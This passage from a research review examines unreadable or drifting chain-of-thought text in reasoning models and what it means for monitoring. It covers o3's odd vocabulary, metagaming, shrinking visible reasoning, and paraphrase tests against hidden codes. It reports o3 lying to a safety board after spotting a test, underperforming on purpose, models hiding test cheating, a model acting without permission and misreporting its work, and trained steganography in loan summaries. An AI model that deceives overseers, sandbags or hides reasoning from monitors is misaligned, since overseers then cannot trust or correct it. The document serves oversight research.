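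Several of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs. This seems to conflict with Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that drift is unpredictable, although the two teams used different models and pressures. The starting model may already be prone to producing particular junk tokens, which the SPAR team suggests checking.

When the reward favoured divergence from the reference model, the 1.5- or 7-billion-parameter models solved the problem in plain English and then increased their reward by repeating something like "!$" hundreds of times.

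The team doubts that its models learned encoded reasoning, meaning reasoning hidden in text that only the model can use. In nearly every example, the readable parts contained everything needed to reach the answer. The nonsense mostly replaced filler or came after the solution. When asked what it meant, the models restated the problem or the answer.

That last observation is weak evidence, because a model might use a token without being able to explain it. The readable steps are better evidence, though they don't rule out that the gibberish helps somewhat. The team did not test this directly, but proposes training fresh copies of the starting model on the traces with and without the gibberish and comparing the results. One commenter on the post expects longer training to lead the model to use the gibberish, since once it is in the trace anyway, a model that makes even slight use of it should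 get more reward than one that ignores it.

### Gibberish in a large coding model

High temperatures and rewards for divergence are unusual, so these runs don't establish that ordinary training rewards nonsense. Commenters debating whether it does often cite a short passage in *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. *CWM* reports that gibberish usually earns lower rewards and declines early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later because some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. This happened especially when the model worked as an agent on software problems. Those attempts could run to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, which left more room for nonsense that didn't spoil the result.

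Meta's remedy was to discard any attempt with a token that met two conditions:

- It was rare, with a position above 100,000 in a vocabulary of 128,256 that runs roughly from common to rare.
- The model had given it a probability below about one in a million, which is less likely than a token picked from the vocabulary at random.

The filter stopped the increase and worked better than detectors that used only probability and position in the text. Meta gives no figures for how common the gibberish was or how the filter affected performance. The passage is still useful because the strange text was unintended, and because removing the suspect attempts stopped its growth, as one would expect if their rewards had been driving it. Meta also trained without a KL penalty, which might have limited the gibberish. The filter targets random text, so it would not catch "lantern" or "vantage" if the model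 had come to write them with confidence.

### What length penalties do to wording

Pressure to be brief is a natural suspect for compressed shorthand, and developers apply it routinely. The SPAR team hoped to create shorthand this way, using the reward

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |token budget − tokens used|

The penalty for missing the budget by 500 tokens equals the reward for a correct answer. With a budget of 10 tokens on some problems and 500 on others, the 7-billion-parameter model cut its responses on the 10-token problems to about 270 tokens and still got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% on the others. Longer runs with tighter budgets destroyed the reasoning instead of compressing it. One model with a budget of 50 was asked how many metres A wins a 200-metre race by if A takes 18 seconds and B takes 7 seconds longer. The model wrote that the speeds were known,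 gave the answer as 14 three times in its trace instead of the correct 56, and hit its budget exactly. In another run, the budgets shrank gradually until responses averaged about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The text remained generally legible, and the model moved some of its calculations from the trace to the final response.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a similar loss for Llama-3.2-1B with a penalty of 0.005 per token. Over 50 steps, the average GSM8K response shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward, excluding a KL penalty, still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the length penalty was large enough that short guesses earned more than longer, more accurate responses. Meta's penalty was milder. At first it reduced the reward for a correct answer only beyond 8,000 tokens,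 and it had been removed by step 10,000.

Length control can even make responses long and repetitive. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes failed runs in which responses ended up stuck at the 4,096-token limit, repeating the same phrase or short paragraph dozens of times. The reward favoured short correct answers but didn't penalize padding in wrong ones. Once the traces had become too short to support the answers, success was close to random and nothing kept the responses short.

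A length target that is too high may also cause problems. A commenter on the SPAR post had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its traces kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for it to reason usefully. Rewarding traces of about 1,000 tokens, give or take 200, produced rambling, barely coherent text, while the text stayed normal with a looser target of around 600. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that strange text can come from filler.

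*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a study of grammar, shows the clearest effect on wording. It used pairs of constructions in which "that" is optional, as in "I think that it will rain" and "I think it will rain". Both versions were valid solutions to the training task, and the model had no instruction to write densely. With any length penalty and no KL regularization, the model used the short version more than 98% of the time, whereas people choose according to context. A tiny bonus for brevity should produce this kind of shift when wording doesn't affect correctness. Each sentence is still good English, but the optional words often help a reader see how a sentence fits together, and a text that drops all of them could be tiring to follow.

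None of these experiments produced dense shorthand that the model could still reason in. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* also argues against compression as the explanation for strange chains of thought, though its author presents it as quick thoughts about a small experiment. Larger models might develop such shorthand, since they can do more of the work between written tokens.

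### Isolating a cause

When a finished model writes nonsense, outsiders usually can't tell whether the reward, the sampling temperature, a length target or the examples it imitated caused it, and the developer may not have disclosed any of them. This is one reason the dispute over production models has been hard to settle. In a small run, researchers can remove one possible cause and repeat the training. The SPAR team removed the entropy bonus when training on GSM8K, and the nonsense largely disappeared. Researchers can also read the starting model's traces and use several seeds to see how much the wording varies by chance.

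Sullivan and Koller's comparison of RLVR with fine-tuning is stronger than their comparison of novel and familiar tasks, because only the first started from the same model. They plan to add more datasets, and the most informative addition would be to train a single base model on problems it can often solve and, separately, on problems it almost never can. If the wording drifted only in the second case, differences between model families could not explain the drift.

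## Unusual vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI and Anthropic models

The best-documented strange wording in a widely used model comes from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI normally hides its models' full reasoning traces from users, but it let Apollo Research read o3's. Apollo studies whether AI systems could covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In September 2025, the two organizations published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, about a way to train models not to do this. The paper also documents words that recur in o3's traces, including "watchers", "vantage", "disclaim", "illusions", "marinade" and "craft".

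### How common the words are

The researchers compared how often words appeared in the traces and in web text from 2017, before modern language models could have influenced it. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces.

That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how common the word is on the web. If "overshadow" makes up one in ten million words there, 60,000 times that rate is 0.6%, or about one word in 170. If it makes up one in a million, the result is 6%, or about one in 17.

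Averages can also hide clustering. If one trace repeats a word 200 times and 99 others never use it, the average is two per trace. Something similar happened with "marinade", which occurs 114 times in the published traces from one test, 100 of them in the phrase "—they parted disclaim marinade".

The vocabulary also appeared outside tests of deception. Bronson Schoen of Apollo, the paper's first author, said in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, that the words were even more frequent, per token of reasoning, on the science questions in GPQA. There is no one to deceive in a chemistry problem, so an attempt to hide bad plans is unlikely to explain the vocabulary. The mix of words also varied by task, with "illusions" dominating some and "marinade" unusually common in others.

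### What can be said about their meaning

Schoen and his colleagues first hoped to define each word, as in a dictionary, but found that the meanings depended too much on context. The table gives the readings that seem most defensible. It also includes "Myself" (with a capital M) and "Redwood" (the name of an AI safety organization).

| Word | Most plausible reading | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
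| craft | Prepare the answer, as in "let's craft" | Usually clear |
| watchers | People or programs that might check the model's work | Fairly consistent |
| Redwood | Almost anything related to AI safety or testing | Loose, but usually on that subject |
| Myself | The model, or the copy of it now running | Disputed |
| illusions | A pretence or false appearance | Often no clear sense |
| disclaim | Deny or renounce | Clearer in phrases than alone |
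| vantage | A view of something | The sentence often works without it |
| marinade | None established | Mostly appears in repeated phrases |

Schoen suspects that "Myself" often refers to whatever is writing the reasoning, and not to the "ChatGPT" that addresses the user. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can cooperate with or betray the other, the model reasoned that its opponent was probably ChatGPT, whose training would make it cooperate, so "Myself" could betray it. Other readers think the word usually just means "I".

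Schoen estimated that the odd terms make good sense roughly a third of the time. This is an impression from extensive reading, and he didn't describe a sample or a scoring method. He also pointed out that the uses he can follow are those closest to ordinary English, which are the easiest to recognize. The other two-thirds could include meanings he missed as well as words that mean nothing.

When the words do make sense, their meanings are usually close to the dictionary ones. Schoen has never seen o3 use "illusions" for something unrelated, such as a truck. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, by contrast, "punk" reliably meant "child", though the new sense was arbitrary. Schoen's best guess is that training first made o3 repeat certain words and that the model then learned uses for some of them. Reading the text alone can't confirm this. The next section covers experiments that test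 whether odd text serves a function.

### Reading one passage

A trace that Schoen and his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, read on the podcast mixes sense and nonsense. It comes from a version of o3 that had not yet had safety training. The researchers asked the model to complete a survey about its preferences and told it that a future copy of itself would use the answers to decide what tools and permissions to grant it. Early in the trace, the model considers what it might ask for.

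| Words in the trace | What a reader can follow | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "We have ability to run bash commands already" | The model can already run commands on a computer | Nothing |
| "makes illusions" | It follows a mention of internet access as a possible upgrade | Whether it adds anything |
| "illusions of survey to choose capabilities for overshadowing illusions" | The model connects this survey with earlier ones about capabilities | What either "illusions" means, and what overshadows what |
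| "memory of glimpsed task from vantage of myself, foundation" | The model may be relying on something it saw in training | What "vantage" and "foundation" add |

A reader can broadly tell that the model is reviewing its tools, listing possible upgrades and trying to remember similar tasks, but it is much harder to tell what it concludes about those tasks.

Some of the confusion came from the prompt. Schoen had mistyped "later deployment" as "layer deployment", and the models he tested treated this as a real term. He had also copied the label "AIDE" from another research project to make the task look realistic, and the trace refers to "aid" tasks.

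Readable parts of the reasoning may also be false. Schoen has seen the model falsely write, in capital letters, that it remembered an exact prompt from training. He compares this kind of recall to half-remembering which paper a fact came from.

The researchers then asked the model to send a copy of its survey answers to a safety board, which would refuse the upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. The model wrote in plain words that this was obviously a disguised test of deception. After several more pages of reasoning, it gave the board different answers anyway. A monitor could easily have understood the most important sentence in the trace, but the trace doesn't make clear why the model lied.

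Researchers can sometimes answer such questions with experiments when reading the traces isn't enough. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, o3 often gave five or more different reasons for its actions. The researchers changed the scenario one detail at a time and found that o3 underperformed only when its own deployment or capabilities were at stake. Schoen says that going through the traces to rule out innocent explanations was probably the most time-consuming part of the 2025 paper.

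### How the vocabulary changed during training

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post by Schoen and OpenAI's Jenny Nitishinskaya that tracks some of these words through o3's training. The post uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. In one test, the scenario involves a log of measurements that exceed a required limit, but the model speculates about how a grader will score its response.

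Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". As training went on, the model used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story. Early on, a "watcher" might be whatever checked the answer to a problem within the story, but later the model wrote about watchers who might judge its answers as a whole.

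OpenAI describes this as a change in the meaning of the terms, but the semantic drift is mild. "Watcher" still means someone who watches and now refers to a different watcher, much as "the boss" refers to someone else after a person changes jobs. "Scoreboard" has drifted further from its literal meaning, since a training process has no actual scoreboard, but the metaphor is easy to follow.

Part of the shift may also reflect a change of subject. The model was thinking about oversight more, so any word for a judge would refer to outside judges more often. The ordinary word "reward" shows the same pattern in the same analysis. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether "watchers" changed more than plain words such as "grader" in the same traces.

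In the test about the log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Metagaming also increased without any training on alignment tests. On those tests, the share of traces in which the model said that someone might be checking its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

"Disclaim" and "overshadow" stand out in a frequency count because they are rare elsewhere, but OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot "watchers" and "aggregator". A monitor that searched for words like "grader" would miss these two, but a language model that read the whole sentence would probably do better.

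The repeated loops seem to have a different origin. Some traces from the finished o3 repeat phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" many times. The model sometimes seems to be trying to stop, and Schoen has seen it write that it is going insane and that it needs to get "marinade" out of its brain. He also examined traces from before safety training and reported that they had much of the odd vocabulary but far fewer loops. Safety training, he said, seemed to have directly caused the worst examples. This surprised him because he had understood that OpenAI believed safety training had little effect on readability.

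OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier traces, so outsiders can't verify the difference in rates. If Schoen is right, the text that people most often cite as the result of rewarding answers came largely from a stage that, by his account, also trained the reasoning itself through supervised fine-tuning. The changes in "watchers" and "scoreboard" appeared during capability training, so they fit Sullivan and Koller's account better. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed every pressure this training applied, and a length penalty, for instance, could also have affected the wording.

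Safety training didn't reliably remove metagaming either. Between the last capability checkpoint and the deployed model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in the test about the log, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test of underperformance. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the first test or only stopped writing about it.

### Later OpenAI models

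The evaluator METR has published excerpts from the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both sets include words familiar from o3, such as "marinade" and "illusions". METR also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was being evaluated but named the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI's metagaming post suggests that this may not be just a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or testing. In OpenAI's own tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

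GPT-5 also had a new peculiarity of sometimes ending a sentence with an empty space and quotation marks in place of a noun. In the baker's problem, this would look like "now subtract the ' "". Schoen finds these gaps especially annoying. A reader can guess at the meaning of an odd word like "vantage" by comparing many uses of it, but this doesn't work for a gap, which could stand for anything.

The vocabulary persists across the three models, but each model may not have developed it separately. GPT-5 could have inherited the words if OpenAI trained it from the same base model as o3, or on some of o3's traces. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did either, so the three models may be one case of drift rather than three.

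Apollo found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 non-Latin tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for GPT-5. The blogger thezvi quotes these percentages in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model.

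Non-Latin tokens increased about 34-fold, but more than 99% of tokens were still in Latin script. Apollo reports that the foreign words often make sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they are more common when the reasoning has degraded into loops. Most of this is therefore language mixing like that in R1-Zero. Counting tokens by script is an imperfect measure of mixing because it misses French and Spanish words and may include Greek letters in formulas.

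Schoen has also seen traces that researchers extracted from more recent commercial models without the developers' permission. "Let's craft" is still common in them. In one, a model that can't find a solution adds the single word "gloom", which is unusual but easy to understand. Users have made related complaints about the text that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 write for them, especially after long tasks, when the models start using their own labels without explaining them.

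### The apparent leak from Claude Fable 5

In July 2026, a Reddit user posted what seemed to be raw reasoning from Claude Fable 5 that had appeared in Anthropic's web interface. It was dense and apparently full of logical symbols such as ∃, which means "there exists". Readers disagreed about whether this was how Fable usually reasons or a random breakdown. One who had read many traces from openly available models said that those models sometimes break down, but never while still doing useful work, which Fable seemed to be doing here.

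If the text is genuine, it looks more like compressed shorthand than like o3's vocabulary. Logical symbols have fixed meanings, so someone who knows the notation can read them. An invented version of the baker's problem in this style would be "∃ r: 3×12 − 20 = r ⇒ r = 16". Readers who don't know the notation would struggle with a long trace like this, but a language-model monitor probably wouldn't. A single trace can't show whether Fable often writes like this, and a software fault could also have produced it.

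Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 briefly acknowledges that some of its models' reasoning is illegible and prints an example. This adds to the evidence from the leak, though one example isn't enough to tell how common unreadable text is in these models. People who have read traces from several developers' models generally describe Claude's as closer to ordinary English than o3's, and researchers disagree about why.

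A reasoning trace can be in plain English and still not be candid. According to Schoen, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how often models cheated on its cybersecurity tests with how often they mentioned the cheating in their reasoning, and Fable was the least likely to mention it. Schoen therefore worries more about very polished traces than messy ones. He takes odd wording as a sign that training hasn't put much pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good.

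### GPT-6 Astra writes less

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored compared with previous models. Much of the decrease seems to come from the model writing less. In The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers say that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI agrees that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says that it did not intend this.

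When a model answers the baker's problem with only "16", its language hasn't drifted, but a monitor has no reasoning to read. The loss for oversight may be as great as if the model had written gibberish. The remedies differ, though, because translating the trace or rewarding plain English would not recover a step that the model never wrote down.

Writing less may not account for the whole decrease, because Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", according to the system card. The gap therefore remains when the models produce similar amounts of text. Astra is also better at changing its reasoning on request. When OpenAI told the models to alter their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, according to Financial Express. OpenAI considers this ability undesirable because reasoning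 that a model can control is less reliable for monitoring.

Neither result indicates a private vocabulary. OpenAI writes in the system card that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. The reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose October release OpenAI cancelled, included acting without the user's permission and giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and none concerned wording.

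OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of monitorability and examined how it changes with pretraining, reinforcement learning and the amount of computation a model uses to answer. A later OpenAI study covered models from GPT-5 to Astra. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the study found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without a detailed written record, and attributed this to greater ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. The summary mentions no measurements of vocabulary, language mixing or changes in meaning, so it isn't evidence that Astra's wording is either stranger or plainer than o3's.

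The study also concerns developers' choice between a fairly small model with long reasoning and a stronger model with short reasoning. Earlier work by OpenAI had found that the small model can sometimes match the stronger one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation to answer. Developers serving millions of requests therefore have a financial reason to prefer the model that writes less, regardless of the words it uses.

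### What outsiders can't see

Nearly everything the public knows about these traces comes from published excerpts, which people tend to choose because they are strange. Such excerpts can't show how common the strange text is. For o3, frequency counts show that the unusual vocabulary was common, and the 2025 paper usually prints randomly selected examples alongside the chosen ones. There are no comparable word counts for GPT-5, Fable 5 or Astra.

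The summaries that users see aren't evidence that the reasoning itself is readable, because another model rewrites it in normal prose. The researchers who extracted hidden traces could compare some of them with the official summaries. Schoen recalls one trace that described a task as annoying, while its summary described the task as an exciting challenge. A summarizer that removes a complaint would probably also replace "vantage" and "marinade" with ordinary words.

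Even with full access, researchers have trouble reading the traces because they have become so long. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran to about 100 million tokens. At 300 tokens a minute, a person would need nearly three years of full-time work to read it. The institute had other models pick out the important parts, but even those came to an enormous amount of text. Schoen doubts that models are good at noticing the subtle oddities he looks for, which would include a familiar word used with a slightly different meaning.

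Outsiders also can't rerun the training or edit the traces to see what changes. Anyone can download OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and read its full reasoning, so it might have allowed such experiments, but Apollo didn't find the unusual vocabulary when it tested the model.

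## Tests of whether models use their unreadable text

Strange wording is a bigger problem for oversight if the model needs it to reach the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by removing or replacing the wording and measuring the change in accuracy. Outside researchers have mostly run these tests on openly available models such as R1 and QwQ-32B.

### Jose's study of fourteen models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models science questions from GPQA-Diamond with the multiple-choice options removed. Ten of the models had learned to reason through RLVR: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, a Qwen3 model and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models that had learned to reason by imitating R1.

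GPT-4o graded each trace in chunks of about 5,000 characters, on a scale starting at 1 for clear text. A score of 3 meant the text was somewhat condensed, and scores above 5 meant it was hard to monitor. One R1 chunk that scored 5 contains the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", in which a composer's name interrupts a chemical term.

All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote unreadable traces, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, R1's starting point, almost never wrote unreadable text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Traces usually began clearly and became less readable later, and they were less readable on harder questions.

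Jose then tested whether QwQ used its unreadable text. He cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave QwQ only the part before the cut, and made it answer immediately. The paper's abstract reports that this reduced accuracy by 53%, while Jose's post reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers.

These figures measure different things and can describe the same result. If both are relative changes and every answer was either right or wrong, accuracy would have fallen from about 40% to 19%, and wrong answers would have risen from about 60% to 81%. The grading also allowed partly correct answers, so the real rates, which neither the abstract nor the post gives, may differ.

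Jose also took 100 samples from QwQ on each question and checked whether the more readable traces were more often correct. The average correlation was close to zero (0.061). The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 samples, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction.

He concluded that QwQ made some use of its unreadable text but reasoned no better with it than with ordinary language.

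### Why the R1 results failed to replicate

The blogger nostalgebraist had often used R1 and found its traces fluent even on hard problems. Jose's examples looked more like "token soup", the seemingly random tokens R1 produces when a hosting company sets it up badly. Jose had run R1 on the host Targon. For *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on another host, Novita.

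| R1 on 100 questions, three attempts each | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average unreadability score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita trace scored above 5 for unreadability, and even the three that scored 5 made sense. The small rise in correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in incorrect ones is less likely to be. On questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's.

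These accuracy figures suggest that Targon's version was the faulty one. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the model's weights in the same 8-bit format. This counts against Jose's earlier explanation that some hosts returned readable text because they stored the weights at reduced precision, as hosts often do to save memory. The exact fault is unknown. Jose had also noticed that a lower sampling temperature reduced the gibberish, which would make sense if the software was drawing too many unlikely tokens. Each stray token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so errors could build up over a long trace.

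The clean final answers are harder to explain, because a fault of this kind should affect them too. Nostalgebraist has sometimes seen it do so, and errors have less time to build up in final answers because they are much shorter than traces.

Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have compared the hosts' accuracy himself instead of relying on their labels. He still found the QwQ experiments interesting and thought they were probably less sensitive to the choice of host, though he wasn't confident of this.

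Bernick (2026), in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also failed to reproduce the R1 results. Her least readable new trace, which scored 5, was a very long attempt at a chemistry problem that repeated the same doubts in clear sentences. GPT-4o gave Jose's original traces much the same scores as before, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the difference. Because Bernick also used Novita, her rerun adds little evidence about how R1 behaves on other hosts.

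### What the grading model was measuring

When Bernick reran QwQ, by contrast, GPT-4o scored its traces as about as unreadable as those from Jose's run, or more so. But other grading models, given the same traces and instructions, produced substantially different scores from GPT-4o's. A single grader can therefore score consistently without measuring what researchers want it to measure.

Bernick found two features that raised the unreadability scores without making the text meaningless. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score as highly unreadable. She had GPT-4o-mini translate a random sample of the foreign snippets, and it rated nearly all of them coherent in context. Those ratings come from another model, but they fit the earlier evidence that a bilingual reader can follow most mixed-language text. Traces with many phrases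 such as "wait" and "maybe I messed up" also scored as less readable, although a reader can easily understand that the model is confused.

This affects how to interpret Jose's QwQ experiments, because the text after his cut may have included sound reasoning in Chinese and repeated attempts to correct a mistake. Both could help the model answer. The correlation of 0.061 also combines the effects of language mixing, confusion and real gibberish. Confused attempts probably fail more often, which could hide any benefit from the rest.

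Roytburg and colleagues tested the usefulness of traces from 12 reasoning models without relying on a grader's opinion. They gave weaker models the opening portions of the traces and measured how much these helped. R1 ranked third and QwQ fourth, so both must write a good deal that other models can use. However, the test covered only problems that all 12 models had solved, and Jose found the most unreadable text on hard questions.

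| Jose's result | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| R1 often writes gibberish | Probably due to faulty hosting |
| R1-Zero often writes gibberish | Uncertain, since it may have had the same problem and is no longer available through an API |
| QwQ's traces score as unreadable | Reproduced, but the scores partly reflect Chinese and hesitation |
| QwQ does worse when its trace is cut | Similar with smaller chunks, but the cause is disputed |
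| Readability barely predicts QwQ's success | Not rerun, and depends on the same grader |
| Claude's traces are mostly readable | Unchallenged for the models tested |

### The problem with cutting a trace short

Even with a perfect grader, Jose's test would remove readable reasoning along with the unreadable text. Suppose a trace for the baker's problem reads, "Three trays of 12 make 36. Vantage marinade. 36 − 20 = 16." Cutting it at "vantage" also removes the subtraction. The model may then get the answer wrong even though the odd words contributed nothing to it.

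A commenter on Jose's post raised this objection and predicted that deleting only the nonsensical words would do little harm. Jose replied that models have trouble identifying those words. When he asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage, it only said it was confused. He also repeated the experiment with 500-character chunks and got similar results. Smaller chunks locate the first unreadable passage more precisely, but the test still discards everything after it.

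A useful control would be to cut readable QwQ traces at similar points and make the model answer immediately. If accuracy fell just as much, the loss would come from stopping early. Jose tried letting QwQ continue reasoning after the cut, but it often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed.

Deleting individual words also poses a problem because the model may never have seen a trace with such gaps. Changes in format alone can reduce accuracy. In exploratory tests for Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), asking a model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%, even when no other model reworded them.

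Bernick instead gave QwQ complete traces and measured whether each one made it more accurate than usual on that question. The traces that GPT-4o scored as less readable raised accuracy more, but this effect disappeared once she controlled for length. Longer traces may contain both more useful work and more text that GPT-4o scores as less readable. She described this only in a comment, without figures, because she didn't trust the readability scores.

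### Four explanations and what they predict

A better test lets a model get used to the edited traces before measuring its accuracy:

1. Collect traces that led to correct answers.
2. Make a second set with the odd text deleted, replaced by dots or paraphrased.
3. Fine-tune one copy of a model on the original traces and another on the edited ones.
4. Compare their accuracy on new problems.

The results would help distinguish four explanations for the unreadable text. It could be a useless artefact of unstable training or faulty software. It could be vestigial, meaning that training reinforced it because it accompanied success. It could give the model extra computation, because the model does some internal work for every token it reads or writes, whatever the token means. Or it could be an efficient private code that carries information only the model can use.

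The table gives the expected effect on accuracy after retraining. The last column gives the expected relationship between odd text and success across many attempts at the same question.

| Explanation | Delete | Replace with dots | Paraphrase | Odd text and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless artefact | No loss, perhaps a gain | No loss | No loss | Unrelated, or worse results |
| Vestigial text | No loss | No loss | No loss | Possibly better results, through the good reasoning nearby |
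| Buys computation | Loss | Little loss | Little loss at equal length | Better results with more tokens |
| Efficient private code | Loss | Loss | Loss, if the code disappears | Better results at equal length |

The first two explanations make the same predictions after retraining. Deleting the text without retraining might distinguish them, but studying how the text spread during training would be more informative. Deletion could confuse a model that has come to expect its vestigial text, and it could also confuse a model that has got used to an artefact present throughout its training.

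Jose calls text "vestigially useful" if it triggers useful computation without carrying meaning. Biddulph objected in a comment that vestigial text is useless by definition. He proposed the deletion test and suggested using the dots to check whether the text was giving the model extra computation.

Correlations are the weakest of these tests. A model might write odd text mainly when an attempt is going badly, which would make useful text look harmful. Jose also pointed out that unreadable reasoning could help a model and still be worse than readable reasoning. His near-zero correlation is some evidence against a private code much better than English, but it doesn't show that the text is useless.

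Jose wanted to try retraining on paraphrased traces but never got around to it. Another commenter, who had run Anthropic's paraphrasing experiment, was 90% confident that deleting the unreadable text and retraining would lower the performance of any of Jose's models by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as unreadable as o3's. They may both be right, since R1's and QwQ's traces are much more readable than o3's.

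### Retraining on paraphrased traces

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers took 10,000 traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which had led to correct answers on math problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on either the originals or the paraphrases. The two versions were almost equally accurate on MATH, a set of competition problems.

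They also fine-tuned a weaker base model on traces with words missing at random. Removing 5% of the words slightly reduced accuracy, and removing 20% reduced it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for original and paraphrased traces, so the result doesn't suggest that the original wording contained a fragile hidden code. The experiment shows that deletion has to be selective, because removing ordinary words can reduce accuracy even after fine-tuning.

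Anthropic repeated the paraphrasing test for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. It used 11,000 mathematical traces from a version of the model that had completed most of its reinforcement learning. The paraphraser copied less of the original wording than before. The two retrained versions again scored very similarly, this time on AIME 2025.

Both experiments began with readable traces and tested whether ordinary-looking text contained hidden information that the model later used, for example in the choice between bullets and numbers. They are good evidence that these Claude models didn't depend on exact wording to solve mathematics problems. They don't test whether gibberish is useful, because a paraphraser given "vantage marinade" would have to omit it, copy it or invent a meaning for it.

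Another test is to retrain models on damaged text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on traces for school mathematics were nearly as accurate when 10% of the tokens in some of the training sentences were in random order. None of the traces these models then wrote passed a check for valid reasoning. A trace can therefore help a model even if it is a poor derivation, though the paper doesn't establish what computation produced the answers.

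### How paraphrasing can mislead

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested whether paraphrasing removes hidden information. They trained models to summarize loan applications and hide the applicant's nationality in the summary. Another step used the summary to accept or reject the loan. In this artificial dataset, the decision depended entirely on nationality, and the financial facts alone predicted the decision only about 70% of the time.

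The researchers tried six hiding places and two paraphrasing prompts. They adapted the milder prompt from Anthropic's 2025 prompt, and in the other they told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible code. Accuracy was 100% for all six hiding places before paraphrasing.

| Where the summary hid the nationality | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or lowercase headings | 100% | 61% |
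| Numbers or dashes in lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral or sceptical assessment | 100% | 95% |
| Positive or negative reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser left most of the codes largely intact. The aggressive one disrupted them more but damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries, in one case turning annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. Neither could remove a code that was part of the text's meaning, because a faithful paraphrase preserves meaning.

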